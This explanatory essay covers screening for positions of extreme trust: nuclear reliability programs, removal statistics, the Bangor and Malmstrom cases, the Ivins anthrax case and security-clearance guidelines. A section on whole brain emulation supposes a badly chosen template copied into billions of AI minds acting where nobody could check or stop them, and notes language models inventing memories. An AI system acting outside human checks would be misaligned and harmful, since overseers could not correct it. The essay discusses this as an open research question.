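# Screening and Vetting People for Positions of Extreme Trust

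## What is vetting for positions of extreme trust meant to find out?

Vetting is how an institution checks people before giving them access, authority or secrets, and often for as long as they have them. Most vetting deals with ordinary risks such as theft or incompetence, but in a few positions one person could do enormous harm, either within minutes or through years of secret betrayal. Governments vet the people who handle nuclear weapons and state secrets, space agencies vet astronauts, and many employers give job applicants questionnaires meant to predict dishonesty. In each case the institution has to forecast how a particular person will behave.

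The officers who launch the Minuteman III, the United States' land-based intercontinental missile, work in crews of two. Wiese, in *The myth of the big red button*, an Air Force public affairs article, explains that both crew members have to operate a key and a set of switches at the same moment to send the missile one "launch vote". A launch takes votes from two separate crews, so one crew can't launch alone. If a crew tries to block an authorized launch, other crews can override it.

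The Air Force needs to predict whether each officer would turn the key if the president ordered it, and whether he would ever help to launch without that order. These two requirements are in tension. According to Wiese, the military's Personnel Reliability Program (PRP), which certifies and watches people who work with nuclear weapons, tries to exclude anyone who might launch without orders or might not launch when ordered. A 1963 magazine article that appears in the National Park Service's *Missileers* described the ideal officer as someone who would fire "in the chaos of nuclear combat—and not before". The article also noted that intelligence had a drawback, because the more intelligent the officer, the sooner the routine would bore him.

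No missileer has ever received an order to launch a nuclear-armed Minuteman III at an adversary, according to the Department of Defense. The Air Force therefore has to infer how an officer would respond to one from simulator drills, medical records, debts and the opinions of colleagues.

### Reliability, loyalty and trustworthiness

Reliability, loyalty and trustworthiness are different properties, and good evidence for one can be quite poor evidence for another. Yet people use the words more or less interchangeably, and the official criteria combine them. The nuclear program's rulebook, the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015), requires people to be dependable and mentally alert, and also to have personal integrity, sound judgment and "allegiance to the United States". One official then makes a single overall judgment.

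Reliability means performing assigned duties dependably under rules and supervision. It's the easiest of these to study because the institution observes it constantly. Missile crews train every month in a simulator, where instructors put them through fires, security emergencies and war orders. If an officer skips steps, someone will eventually see it.

Loyalty is attachment to an institution and its aims, and a reliable person may lack it. A spy on a missile crew, for example, would have good reason to be highly reliable until the betrayal, to avoid suspicion. Loyalty also doesn't guarantee good conduct. A devoted officer might hide a colleague's mistake to protect the unit, or carry out an order he ought to refuse.

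Trustworthiness, in the strict sense, is acting well when one could do otherwise and nobody could detect or prevent it. The nuclear rulebook describes nearly this situation when it defines "technical knowledge" as knowledge that would let someone tamper with a weapon, or with the codes and devices that control it, in a way that "could go undetected during normal monitoring or operations". People who have both this knowledge and access to the weapons hold what the Department of Defense calls critical positions, and they normally need a higher security clearance than people with access alone. The department also uses supervision to reduce how much it needs to trust people. Someone doesn't count as having access if certified colleagues are escorting or watching them and could spot an unauthorized act.

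Trustworthiness is hard to verify because the conduct that would prove it happens when nobody is watching. An employer can't tell from twenty years of clean audits alone whether a person behaved well because of the audits or would have behaved just as well without them. Indirect evidence allows a weak inference. Secret acts sometimes come to light years later, and an employer can set up a temptation and watch covertly, though the stakes in such a test are far lower than in a launch center.

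The Air Force screens for fitness for a role inside a chain of command, not for the morally best people. An officer who concluded after careful thought that turning the key would be wrong, and who refused, would be the kind of officer the program tries to remove, partly because a deterrent that depends on each officer's conscience may not deter. A pass therefore doesn't show how someone would act with nobody above them, which the program doesn't need to assess.

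### Select-out and select-in

Psychologists who do this work distinguish select-out from select-in. Select-out screening removes people with disqualifying problems, such as a serious psychiatric disorder or a pattern of lying. It uses a threshold, and everyone who clears it is treated as equal. Select-in assessment ranks the remaining people by suitability. In Live Science's *The Right (Mental) Stuff*, Kelley Slack, a psychologist on NASA's astronaut selection panel, described the job as finding the "right stuff" while getting rid of people with the "wrong stuff".

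NASA set psychological requirements for astronauts as early as 1958, but *Forty Years of Psychological and Psychiatric Selection of NASA Astronauts* recounts that for many years the psychological part of selection amounted to screening for mental illness. NASA adopted the two-phase system later, as crews prepared to live together on the space station for months at a time. *Screening for Psychopathology Versus Selecting for Suitability*, another presentation on astronaut selection, discusses the different kinds of information the two phases need and the different legal and ethical issues they raise.

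By the 2017 selection the two ran side by side, as Beven, Holland and colleagues (2018), in *Behavioral Components of NASA's 2017 Astronaut Selection*, describe. On the select-out side, the question was whether an applicant had a psychiatric diagnosis, and the answer went to a medical board. This step has historically disqualified about 2 percent of people, so a group of fifty finalists would lose about one. On the select-in side, examiners rated the finalists on six competencies:

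- self-regulation
- resilience
- teamwork
- living in a small group
- operational problem solving
- leading and following

The selection board received that rating as advice. It had to choose 12 astronauts from 50 finalists, so it needed a ranking, because a filter that removed one person would not have helped much.

None of the six headings is about honesty when unobserved. NASA keeps the sub-headings confidential, so honesty may be among them, but the emphasis makes sense for a small crew that has to live and work together for months. Select-in screening finds people with more of whatever qualities the institution decided to look for. The nuclear program leans heavily towards select-out, since most of its suitability factors are problems such as debt, drinking and rule-breaking. Someone who passes has no known problems of those kinds, which isn't enough to show that they are good.

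### How to grade a test

To say whether any of this works, researchers need a few statistical terms. The numbers in the examples that follow are invented.

The *criterion* is the later conduct that a test is supposed to predict. Suppose a chain of shops gives 200 new cashiers a questionnaire to see whether it predicts theft, and over the next year managers catch 10 of them stealing. If 30 actually stole, the chain is testing whether the questionnaire predicts getting caught rather than stealing, and a questionnaire that picks out clumsy thieves will look better than it is. The problem is worse for the missile officers, because nobody has a record of how officers respond to a real launch order. Anyone evaluating their vetting has to use a substitute, such as later removal from duty.

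The *validity coefficient*, written r, is the correlation between test scores and the criterion. Suppose 100 of the cashiers score high and 100 score low, and at the end of the year managers rate half of all 200 as good employees. If r is 0, test scores are unrelated to ratings, so 50 people in each group would get the good rating. If r is 1, the test predicts perfectly, so all 100 high scorers and no low scorers would get it. If r is 0.3, 65 high scorers and 35 low scorers would get it. A chain that hires only high scorers would then get 65 good employees per hundred instead of 50, which is a real gain, but the other 35 hires would not be good employees.

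The *base rate* is the share of a group that has the trait or will commit the act in question. If 5 officers in a group of 1,000 would commit sabotage given the chance, the base rate is 0.5 percent.

A *false positive* is a safe person whom the test wrongly flags. A *false negative* is a dangerous person whom the test wrongly passes. Suppose a test catches 4 of those 5 saboteurs, and wrongly flags about 5 percent of the 995 safe officers:

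| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would commit sabotage | 4 | 1 (false negative) | 5 |
| Would not | 50 (false positives) | 945 | 995 |
| Total | 54 | 946 | 1,000 |

Even with a test this good, 50 of the 54 people it flags would be harmless. When the base rate is this low, even a small error rate among the safe majority produces far more false alarms than real cases. The institution could lower the cutoff to try to catch the fifth saboteur, though it would then flag more safe people. That may be acceptable when there are plenty of applicants and few places. But a lower cutoff only helps if the fifth saboteur scores at least a little worse than the safe officers do. If the test doesn't pick up whatever is wrong with him, the institution could reject nearly everyone and still pass him.

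### Improving a group and certifying a person

In that example, the people who pass include one saboteur, down from five in the original group. For an institution that employs hundreds of officers, this is a big success. Its position is roughly that of a car insurer, which can price policies well without knowing which drivers will crash. The institution can also tolerate the saboteur who got through if its procedures keep one bad officer from doing much alone, as the two-crew requirement does for missile launches.

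Certifying one member of the group is a different task. In the nuclear program, an official certifies a person after reviewing their clearance, health and personnel records, interviewing them, and reaching what the Department of Defense calls "an overall common sense judgment". That is a sensible way to run a workforce. In a much stricter sense, to certify someone is to show, to a stated level of confidence, that their individual risk of serious misconduct is below a stated limit.

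The definition includes a limit on risk, for instance a chance of less than one in 10,000 over a career, because "safe" doesn't mean much without one. It includes a level of confidence because otherwise nobody can say when the evidence is sufficient. And because the claim is about a named person, the average for everyone who passed the test doesn't settle it. If one in a thousand people who pass go wrong, the rate could still be very different among those who passed but are deep in debt, or are about to receive far more power than anyone in the study held.

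Every estimate of an individual's risk comes from data about a group. Doctors, for example, legitimately estimate a patient's chances from what happened to other patients. Certifying a candidate is therefore possible in principle, but it requires a group of people who resemble the candidate in the ways that matter, who faced the same kind of situation, and who are numerous enough for a very low failure rate to show up in the data. Such a group exists for cashiers but not for Minuteman III launch officers, because none of them has ever received a real launch order.

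### Copying a person into a machine

The strict sense of "certify" matters most for whole brain emulation, a technology that doesn't exist yet. An emulation would be a computer model of a particular living person's brain, detailed enough to think and act as that person, called the template, would. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, contrast an emulation with a language model trained on someone's diary. The language model could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would most likely make one up. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it didn't, because it reproduces the causal processes in the brain that wrote the diary. This is why some people concerned with AI safety find the idea attractive. Salamon, in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating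 safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Carl Shulman, argued that the space of possible values is huge and that designing a powerful AI to preserve what humans care about is like threading a needle. An emulation might avoid this problem, because a copy of a decent person should be decent for the same reasons the template is, and nobody has to write human values down for a machine. Salamon called emulations "a relatively known quantity" compared with other AIs, but conceded that human values have downsides too, which the talk illustrated with a slide of marching soldiers.

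By late 2026 the field was still mostly working on flies. *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology, 2026) reported that a consortium had published the complete wiring diagram of a male fruit fly's central nervous system, which has 166,700 neurons and took the equivalent of 44 years of human labor to reconstruct. *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* (The Decoder) reported that a startup, Eon Systems, had connected a model of more than 125,000 fly neurons to a simulated body. The company's own account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), called it "very much a work-in-progress". A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, and the largest piece of one that Zanichelli and colleagues found mapped down to individual synapses was about a cubic millimeter. In a new project, Stanford researchers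 plan to spend five years collecting data for a "digital twin" of the human brain, but *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (The Transmitter, 2026) noted open questions about its feasibility. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons guessed in 2026 that a first human emulation could arrive by the late 2040s for tens of billions of dollars, but said it could easily take 20 to 50 years longer. He doubts that AI will shorten this as much as people might expect, because much of the work is slow physical handling of brain tissue. He also expects the first emulations to be generic, built from many people's data, not copies of particular people. AI risk was his original reason for studying emulation, but AI is moving so fast that he is now less sure emulation will help.

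If copying a particular person becomes possible, somebody will have to choose the template. As with selecting a missile officer, the conduct that matters most is conduct nobody has been able to observe, but this choice is much harder. An air force that picks a thousand officers can tolerate being wrong about one of them. Digital minds can be copied as easily as software, and Salamon thought there could quickly be billions of them, so an institution that was wrong about its one template could be wrong about every copy at once. A better average among the candidates would improve its odds, but it would still be relying on one person. It would want that person certified, in the strict sense, as the template for a transformative AI (one powerful enough to reshape the world), including in situations where perhaps nobody could check or stop what the copy did. It is an open question whether any selection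 process could do that.

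## How do nuclear reliability programs choose and remove people?

The Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) certifies people only in the looser sense of the word. This section examines it in detail because its rules are public, as are the numbers of people it removed between 1975 and 1990.

### How someone gets certified

Each unit must first designate its nuclear positions as critical or controlled. It must keep them to the minimum the mission needs and review the list every year. Under the Department of Defense manual, critical positions include missile crews, bomber pilots, submarine commanders and people who handle launch codes. Controlled positions are for people who can get to a weapon but don't know how to tamper with it, such as crane operators. They also include many of the armed guards around the weapon. Clerks and cooks in the same unit don't need certification.

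A certifying official decides on each candidate. The official is a military or civilian superior who also holds a Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) position and has enough personal contact with the candidate to keep judging them after the decision.

The official first checks the candidate's security clearance. A critical position requires eligibility for Top Secret information and a controlled position requires eligibility for Secret, normally with a background investigation completed in the past five years. If the investigation is still running, the official can grant an interim certification under certain conditions. Guards' entry lists must mark these people as interim. Two of them can't form a two-person team, but one can apparently work near a weapon with a fully vetted partner.

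Next, a clinician called the competent medical authority, or someone trained for the task, reviews the candidate's medical, dental and mental health records. The clinician decides which information bears on reliability and passes it to the certifying official, who decides what to do about it. For most candidates, this is only a review of paperwork. The clinician has to evaluate the candidate directly only if the records are inadequate, and adds a mental health consultation "when indicated". A candidate with a serious but undocumented problem could therefore pass this step without meeting a psychologist.

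The official then reviews the personnel file and what people on the base know about the candidate's behavior, and interviews the candidate in person. The official spends much of the interview explaining the standards, why the job matters, and that members have to report problems in themselves and their colleagues. Candidates are also tested for drugs and have to show that they could learn the technical work. People in certain command-and-control positions are also subject to random polygraph examinations.

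Finally the official makes a judgment, guided by nine headings:

- personal conduct
- emotional, mental and personality disorders
- finances
- criminal conduct
- drugs
- alcohol
- sexual harassment and assault
- security violations
- misuse of computer systems

Each heading comes with a list of worrying signs and a list of mitigating circumstances. Unpaid debts count against a candidate, for example, but count for less if they came from a divorce or a medical emergency and the candidate is making an honest effort to repay. The official weighs everything together, without a score, a set of weights or a stated level of acceptable risk.

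A few findings lead to automatic exclusion, including drug trafficking, a severe substance use disorder, a revoked clearance, any past use of a drug that could cause flashbacks, and the certifying official's own loss of confidence in the person's reliability. The last of these lets an official exclude someone on a hunch, without proving anything specific. This makes sense if officials' hunches are informative, but otherwise it mostly excludes people their superiors dislike.

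### How someone loses certification

Certifying officials have to keep watching the people they have approved, on and off duty. If someone's work makes them hard to observe, the official has to compensate with measures such as extra interviews, credit checks and criminal record checks. The Department of the Air Force's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP)* (2024), a supplement to the Defense Department's manual, adds a drug test every calendar year for certified military personnel.

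When a problem comes up, the official can suspend the person from nuclear duties without starting a formal removal. A suspension lasts up to three months at first, and the official can extend it in three-month steps to a year. If the official concludes that the person no longer meets the standards, the next step is decertification. The official has 15 working days to give the reasons in writing, and a more senior reviewing official then examines the case. If the reviewing official agrees, the removal goes on the person's permanent record.

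People who have been removed can return if the head of the military department or agency approves, the original reason for the removal no longer exists, and they go through the whole initial screening again. Someone removed for an alcohol disorder must have completed intensive treatment and a year of aftercare, and a clinician must give a favorable prognosis.

These programs depend heavily on people reporting things that could lose them, or a friend, the job. A crew member who shows any sign of suicidal behavior faces suspension until a mental health assessment is done. This is surely right for someone who works with nuclear weapons, but it also gives crew members a reason to tell no one. Temporary suspension and reinstatement make speaking up less risky, but some risk remains. The department has made a more careful arrangement for victims of sexual assault, whose clinician can recommend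 a suspension without revealing the reason.

### The Energy Department's version

The Energy Department, whose laboratories and plants design and build the weapons, has a separate system. The department's *Human Reliability Program* (2004) merged two earlier programs. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *General requirements for HRP certification*, members need a "Q" clearance, the department's top-level clearance. Every year they must also pass a supervisor's review, a medical assessment, a management evaluation and a security review. The PRP relies more on continuous observation, with a new background investigation every five years.

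Members of the Department of Energy's Human Reliability Program (HRP) take random drug and alcohol tests at least once every 12 months. According to the department's *What Is the HRP?*, a confirmed positive drug test leads to immediate removal from HRP duties and a review of the person's clearance. Anyone with an alcohol concentration of 0.02 or more is sent home and may not perform those duties for 24 hours.

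The two departments have different rules on past hallucinogen use. The Energy Department requires people to have gone five years without using hallucinogens and to have had no flashbacks from earlier use. The Defense Department excludes anyone who has ever taken a drug that could cause flashbacks. So an engineer who took LSD once, ten years ago, with no after-effects, could be eligible to work on nuclear explosives but not to join a missile crew. Flashbacks may be more dangerous on launch duty than in weapons assembly. If they aren't, either the Defense Department is rejecting safe people or the Energy Department is taking a risk it shouldn't.

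Neither program changed much in 2025 or the first half of 2026. The Defense Department now calls itself the Department of War. Its *DoW Manuals & Publications*, a list with entries up to July 10, 2026, dates the PRP manual's latest change, which was administrative, to May 2022. The Department of Energy's *Zero Based Regulating* (2026), a deregulation measure issued in May, would have made the regulation for that department's program expire after five years unless the department extended it. Most other regulations in the measure would have had only one year, but the department gave this one longer because it judged that the regulation helped protect its people, facilities and materials. The department withdrew the measure on July 9 after critical public comments, as Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026) reports, but an identical proposal was still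 pending.

### What the removal figures show

Abrams (1991), in *Human Reliability and Safety in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons*, put together the Defense Department's annual reports on the PRP for 1975 to 1990. Some of the years look like this:

| Year | People in the program | Removed that year | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 119,625 | 5,128 | 4.3% |
| 1978 | 116,253 | 5,797 | 5.0% |
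| 1983 | 104,772 | 5,085 | 4.9% |
| 1984 | 103,832 | 3,766 | 3.6% |
| 1986 | 97,693 | 2,531 | 2.6% |
| 1990 | 66,510 | 1,900 | 2.9% |

The program shrank by almost half, probably because there were fewer weapons and storage sites and because automated surveillance replaced some guards. The share of people removed each year also fell, from 4 to 5 percent to about 3 percent.

Over the whole period the program removed 66,133 people, for these reasons:

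| Reason | Removed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Drug abuse | 19,863 | 30.0% |
| Mental, physical or character traits | 13,413 | 20.3% |
| Court-martial, serious conviction or contempt for authority | 10,660 | 16.1% |
| Poor attitude or lack of motivation | 10,132 | 15.3% |
| Alcohol abuse | 6,919 | 10.5% |
| Negligence | 5,146 | 7.8% |

Abrams thought the removal rate fell mainly because the military introduced drug testing and a "zero tolerance" policy in 1981. He found no evidence that monitoring had become laxer. Drug use in the armed forces dropped sharply during the 1980s, and removals for drugs dropped with it, while removals for alcohol went up. If he is right, much of the change in the PRP's numbers came from a policy that covered the whole military, so the falling rate is weak evidence that the PRP itself got better at choosing people.

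A removal rate is hard to interpret because it depends on how many members have serious problems, how many of those members officials catch, and how strict the rules are. If the program removes 3 percent of its members in a year, officials may have caught everyone with a serious problem, or only a fifth of the 15 percent who had one. It is also possible that hardly anyone was dangerous and the rules were so strict that most of the people removed had only smoked marijuana on leave. Better initial selection lowers the rate and better detection raises it, so a program that improved at both might report the same rate as before.

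These figures don't show how many people had serious problems that nobody caught, but the alcohol figures allow a rough check. Over the 16 years, the program removed about 0.4 percent of its members a year for alcohol abuse. In a 1988 survey that Abrams cites, 6 percent of US military personnel reported alcohol dependence. If PRP members had been dependent at the same rate, officials would have been removing about one dependent drinker in fourteen each year. Members had passed a screening, so their rate was probably lower. But even if it was only a third of the military's, officials would have been removing about one in five. This comparison is crude, and it sets a survey of one group against the records of another. Still, it makes it hard to believe that the program was catching most of the people whom its own rules would exclude.

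The series also leaves out candidates whom officials rejected at the start. The Defense Department calls that disqualification and counts it separately from decertification, which applies to people already in the program. Two programs could have the same removal rate even if one rejected one candidate in three and the other rejected one in a hundred. Abrams's series stops in 1990, but the services still have to send the department a status report every February. The recommended form has lines for people certified, people awaiting investigation, people removed (by reason) and people reinstated, but none for candidates rejected at screening.

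It is also hard to judge screening by whether disasters happened. Abrams reported that Britain used no special screening for people who handled nuclear weapons, beyond the ordinary checks of fitness for military service. France gave its handlers a written psychological test and re-examined them twice a year. Even if neither country has ever had a rogue launch, that doesn't show that the two approaches work equally well, because would-be saboteurs may be rare, or it may be hard for one person to launch anything.

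### Were 1,900 unstable people on duty?

The US nuclear reliability program removed 1,900 people during 1990. Abrams concluded from this that, on average, at least 1,900 unstable people were in the nuclear forces at any one time. But the number removed in a year does not measure how many unstable people were on duty on a given day.

To estimate how many unfit people are on duty at any moment from the number removed each year, you need to know how long they stay in the job after becoming unfit. If the average delay is three months, about 475 of the people who will eventually be caught are on duty at any moment. If it's two years, the number is 3,800. Abrams's figure is right only if the delay is about a year, and he gives no evidence on that.

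"Unstable" is also the wrong word for most of them. Abrams himself attributes about 27 percent of the 1990 removals, or roughly 500 people, to psychiatric or behavioral problems. The others lost their certification for reasons such as drug use, negligence or a bad attitude, which justify taking someone off nuclear duty but don't make a person mentally unstable. With a three-month delay, about 130 of the 500 would be on duty at once.

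However, these figures leave out the people the program never caught, whose number is unknown. The data are therefore consistent with anywhere from a hundred or so unstable people to several thousand. "At least" was an overstatement, but Abrams had a better argument for his general worry, based on a series of events at a submarine base.

### Deaths at Bangor

The Bangor base in Washington State had about 5,000 servicemen, of whom 1,024 were PRP-certified, and about 1,700 nuclear weapons. Abrams describes four cases from a period of about a year:

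- In January 1989 an 18-year-old Marine guarding the weapons facility killed himself. For weeks he had been talking about suicide, hurting himself and claiming to be the reincarnation of a soldier killed in Vietnam.
- In July 1989 a technician from the submarine *Alaska* murdered an elderly couple in their home. He was in a critical position, as one of the crew members who would carry out an order to fire the missiles.
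- In August 1989 police arrested a Navy reserve commander who had stabbed two people to death. He had earlier commanded a submarine group at Bangor.
- In January 1990 a technician from the submarine *Michigan* shot dead two fellow crew members and a pawnshop clerk, and then killed himself. A lawyer for his family disputed this account and claimed that he was a murder victim himself.

All four had been PRP-certified, and recent reviews had turned up nothing that might have cost them their certification.

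The four cases around Bangor show two different ways the program failed. Four cases around one base can't give a failure rate, especially since Abrams wrote about Bangor because of the cluster. One of the four men had moved on to a reserve unit in Oregon, and none of them did anything to a nuclear weapon.

The first Marine's colleagues had seen behavior that would have led to his decertification if anyone had reported it. Navy investigators later learned that people also knew the *Michigan* technician drank heavily, carried an unregistered handgun and claimed to have been a trained assassin, but none of this had reached his superiors. In both cases, better reporting might have gotten the evidence to the certifying official.

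The case of the *Alaska* technician is more troubling. A Navy review of his records reportedly found no problem with how he had been screened. If that's correct, officials followed the procedure and there was nothing for it to find, yet he later killed two strangers. More diligence wouldn't have helped unless it turned up a kind of evidence that the program wasn't collecting.

Abrams listed five reforms that the Defense Department had not yet made. He wanted a physician to examine every candidate and to know what job the candidate would do. He also wanted an interview about emotional stability, standardized psychological tests, and more systematic monitoring. The current manual partly addresses these reforms. Medical staff now get training in the PRP's purpose, and the rules on continuing evaluation are fairly detailed. But there is still no examination for every candidate and no standard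 psychological test. Nothing in Abrams's data suggests that such a test would have identified the *Alaska* technician.

He also noticed that the department had begun to describe the PRP as "a peacetime program", since following its procedures in wartime might be impractical. Unscreened people could therefore end up in control of nuclear weapons in a crisis, when one person's bad judgment could do the most damage.

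### Cheating at Malmstrom

In January 2014 the Air Force announced that launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had been cheating on a monthly proficiency test. Investigators had found the cheating while looking into drug possession. The Air Force first implicated 34 officers, and within weeks the number had risen to 92, nearly half of the launch officers at the base. Some had shared the answers, and others had known and kept quiet. In March the Air Force removed nine officers from leadership posts, and the commander of the missile wing resigned.

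The officers didn't need to cheat to pass. The pass mark was 90 percent, but many believed that their commanders expected perfect scores and that promotion depended on getting them.

Missile crew members hold critical positions, so the PRP had certified these officers, and the program treats a pattern of dishonesty or rule-breaking as a warning sign. When nearly half of a carefully screened group is involved, the cause is probably their workplace rather than flaws in one or two people that screening missed. These officers may have been no less honest than average when the Air Force selected them. Stricter vetting at the start would have done little about commanders who treated 95 percent as a failure.

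The affair is much better evidence that PRP members may not report each other's lapses than that an officer who cheats on a test to please a superior is likely to misuse a missile. The PRP depends on such reports, but dozens of members at Malmstrom knew about the cheating and said nothing, and it was the drug investigation that uncovered it. The episode also shows that removal rates can mislead. A base that takes dozens of officers off duty in one month looks far worse on paper than it did the month before, when the same officers were cheating and nobody in charge knew.

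### Bruce Ivins and the biological laboratories

Governments face a similar problem with dangerous pathogens, and in one case an insider probably did use the pathogen he worked with. Bruce Ivins was a microbiologist who worked on anthrax at the US Army's infectious disease laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland. The FBI concluded that he sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. He killed himself in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, so the evidence never went before a jury. A National Research Council committee found in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone couldn't establish where the anthrax in the letters came from.

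An expert panel led by the psychiatrist Gregory Saathoff got a court's permission to study Ivins's sealed psychiatric records. In its 2011 report, the panel concluded that his history, which included stalking, break-ins at sorority houses and sabotage of another scientist's research, should have kept him from getting a clearance. The Army could have found some of the warning signs. Ivins had disclosed some psychiatric problems on official forms and had signed releases that would have let officials see his records, but they didn't follow up.

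The panel started from a presumed culprit and looked backwards for signs, which always makes the signs look clearer than they were. Many scientists have had psychiatric treatment, and almost none of them have mailed anthrax. But the panel's case is strong on the break-ins and stalking, which were serious misconduct that would have disqualified Ivins whatever they predicted. Like the *Michigan* technician at Bangor, Ivins kept his access because existing information didn't reach the person who needed it.

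After Ivins's death, the US government considered whether everyone who worked with the most dangerous pathogens should go through something like the PRP. In 2009 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, recommended against such a national program. It found little evidence that the measures used in reliability programs, including psychological testing, could predict which scientists would misuse a pathogen. It also worried that a heavy program would drive good people out of the research. The board preferred to strengthen existing checks and encourage a culture in which laboratory staff notice worrying behavior in colleagues and speak up.

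The board found little evidence that screening predicts misuse, which is different from finding evidence that it doesn't. With so few known cases of misuse, it's hard to see how a study could settle the question. The board's preferred remedy also has little evidence behind it, and it relies on colleagues reporting each other, which failed at Bangor. The government went further than the board had advised. Since 2013, laboratories that hold the pathogens with the greatest potential for misuse have had to assess the suitability of their staff before giving them access and for as long as they have it. Each laboratory designs its own assessment.

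## Do the criteria for security clearances predict betrayal?

The PRP only takes people who have a security clearance or are about to get one, so it inherits the clearance system's mistakes. A clearance is the government's decision that someone may see classified information. More than 3 million people working for the US government and its contractors hold one, according to ClearanceJobs, a trade news site. Hardly any of them could do as much harm in an hour as a missile crew, but one who decides to spy may be able to do so for years.

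### How the government decides

The applicant first fills in a questionnaire about past homes and jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, debts, arrests, drug use and some kinds of mental health treatment. Investigators compare the answers with credit, police and employment records. For a Top Secret clearance, they also interview the applicant and people who know the applicant, such as colleagues and neighbors. Some agencies add a polygraph test.

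The investigators don't make the decision. They send a report to an adjudicator, who judges it against 13 guidelines:

| Guideline | Example of a concern |
|---|---|
| A. Allegiance to the United States | Supporting an attempt to overthrow the government by force |
| B. Foreign influence | Close relatives abroad whom a foreign government could threaten |
| C. Foreign preference | Putting another country's interests above those of the US |
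| D. Sexual behavior | Sexual conduct that is criminal or invites blackmail |
| E. Personal conduct | Lying on the questionnaire |
| F. Financial considerations | Unpaid debts or unexplained wealth |
| G. Alcohol consumption | Drunk driving |
| H. Drug involvement and substance misuse | Taking someone else's prescription drugs |
| I. Psychological conditions | A condition that impairs judgment |
| J. Criminal conduct | A pattern of minor offenses |
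| K. Handling protected information | Taking classified papers home |
| L. Outside activities | Working for a foreign government on the side |
| M. Use of information technology | Breaking into a computer system |

As in the PRP, each guideline lists disqualifying and mitigating conditions, without points or weights. The adjudicator then considers the "whole person": how serious and how recent the conduct was, how old the applicant was at the time, whether they have changed, and whether anyone could use the conduct to pressure them. If doubt remains, the adjudicator is supposed to refuse clearance.

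Many easy cases never reach a human adjudicator because software called eAdjudication approves files with nothing worrying in them. It can't refuse anyone, and it passes the rest to a person. The Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC), the Pentagon's research office for this field, found that the software's rules were so cautious that it often sent clean files to humans too. In a 2019 study summarized in PERSEREC's *Selected Reports*, researchers cut these false alarms by 8.4 percent with two changes, one of which was to stop checking the answer about registering for the military draft.

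An applicant who faces refusal gets a written statement of reasons. For employees of defense contractors, the Department of Defense's *Defense Industrial Personnel Security Clearance Review Program* (1992) sets the procedure. The applicant has 20 days to answer and can ask for a hearing before an administrative judge. The government must prove any facts the applicant disputes, but the applicant must then persuade the judge that granting the clearance would be safe. Either side can take the result to an appeal board.

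### An invented case

Suppose Maria, a 36-year-old engineer, needs a Top Secret clearance for a new job with a defense contractor. Her restaurant failed four years ago and left her owing $40,000. She has repaid $9,000 under a plan she agreed with her creditors. Her mother, a retired teacher, lives in Brazil, and they talk every week. Three years ago, while working two jobs, Maria took a friend's prescription stimulants for a few weeks. Her questionnaire omits one of those jobs, where the manager fired her for missing shifts.

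Maria's debts raise a concern under Guideline F. Her business failure counts as a mitigating condition if it was largely beyond her control and she acted responsibly afterwards, and her repayment plan also helps. Her mother raises a concern under Guideline B. It is probably minor, but it depends on how likely Brazil's government is to try to exploit the relationship and how strong Maria's ties to the United States are. Her stimulant misuse falls under Guideline H. It was brief and happened some years ago, and she can sign a statement accepting that any further misuse would be grounds for losing the clearance.

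The missing job is the biggest risk in Maria's file. If she forgot it, there may be no problem, but a deliberate omission is serious under Guideline E. It counts for much less if she corrected it promptly, before anyone confronted her. She'll probably get the clearance if she calls the investigator the next day to say she left the job out because she was embarrassed, but an adjudicator could well refuse her if she admits it only when the investigator shows her the manager's statement.

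This is a reasonable way to think about Maria, because someone who hides a firing might also hide the loss of a laptop full of secrets. But hiding a firing is much weaker evidence that she would sell those secrets, and the guidelines give no figure for how much more often people who lie on the form go on to spy.

### How often does the government refuse, and have the rules changed?

A denial rate for all first-time applicants is hard to find, but there are better figures for clearance holders who are later the subject of an incident report. The Defense Department's personnel security system recorded 42,708 such reports in the 2016 fiscal year, and a PERSEREC study split them by whether they involved suicide. Only 1.1 percent of the suicide-related reports and 1.4 percent of the others ended in a formal denial or revocation. About 12 percent of each group ended in some loss of eligibility.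 These similar outcomes should reassure people who are afraid to seek help, although suicide-related cases took 7.9 months to resolve, compared with 5.4 for the others.

Even the count of revocations is unreliable. GAO's *Security Clearance Revocations*, a report by Congress's auditors, found that the data systems at the Departments of Defense and Homeland Security did not track complete information on revocations.

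The guidelines change slowly. ClearanceJobs' *New Security Clearance Criteria Released* (2017) traces them to a 1995 executive order that required the government to adopt common standards. The first version appeared in 1997, and the president approved a lightly revised one in December 2005. The current version, Security Executive Agent Directive 4, dates from December 2016 and took effect on June 8, 2017, according to the Department of Energy. It still appears to be in force in late 2026. A guide for applicants by RAND, a research organization, refers readers to it for the full rules.

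Changes in social attitudes drove some of the revisions, according to a 2011 PERSEREC history of the guidelines. For decades, agencies treated gay employees as security risks, on the theory that foreign spies could blackmail them. The 1995 order barred discrimination based on sexual orientation in clearance decisions. The blackmail theory had seemed plausible to a generation of security officials, but the policy itself was part of the reason gay employees had to keep the secret that exposed them to blackmail. Some of today's 13 guidelines could also be wrong, and finding out would require data on how cleared people behave.

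### The 2009 evidence review

In 2009, reviewers working for the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the US intelligence agencies, looked for the evidence behind the guidelines. They reviewed some guidelines together, such as those on foreign influence, foreign preference and outside activities.

They sorted the evidence into three levels because some of it requires more assumptions to apply to the guidelines. Level 1 covered case studies of people who had committed espionage, and statistical analyses of whether the behavior in a guideline is associated with security violations. For example, evidence that cleared people in debt mishandle more secrets than cleared people without debts would bear directly on Guideline F, while evidence that shop workers in debt steal more from the till would be relevant only if that kind of theft is similar enough to spying.

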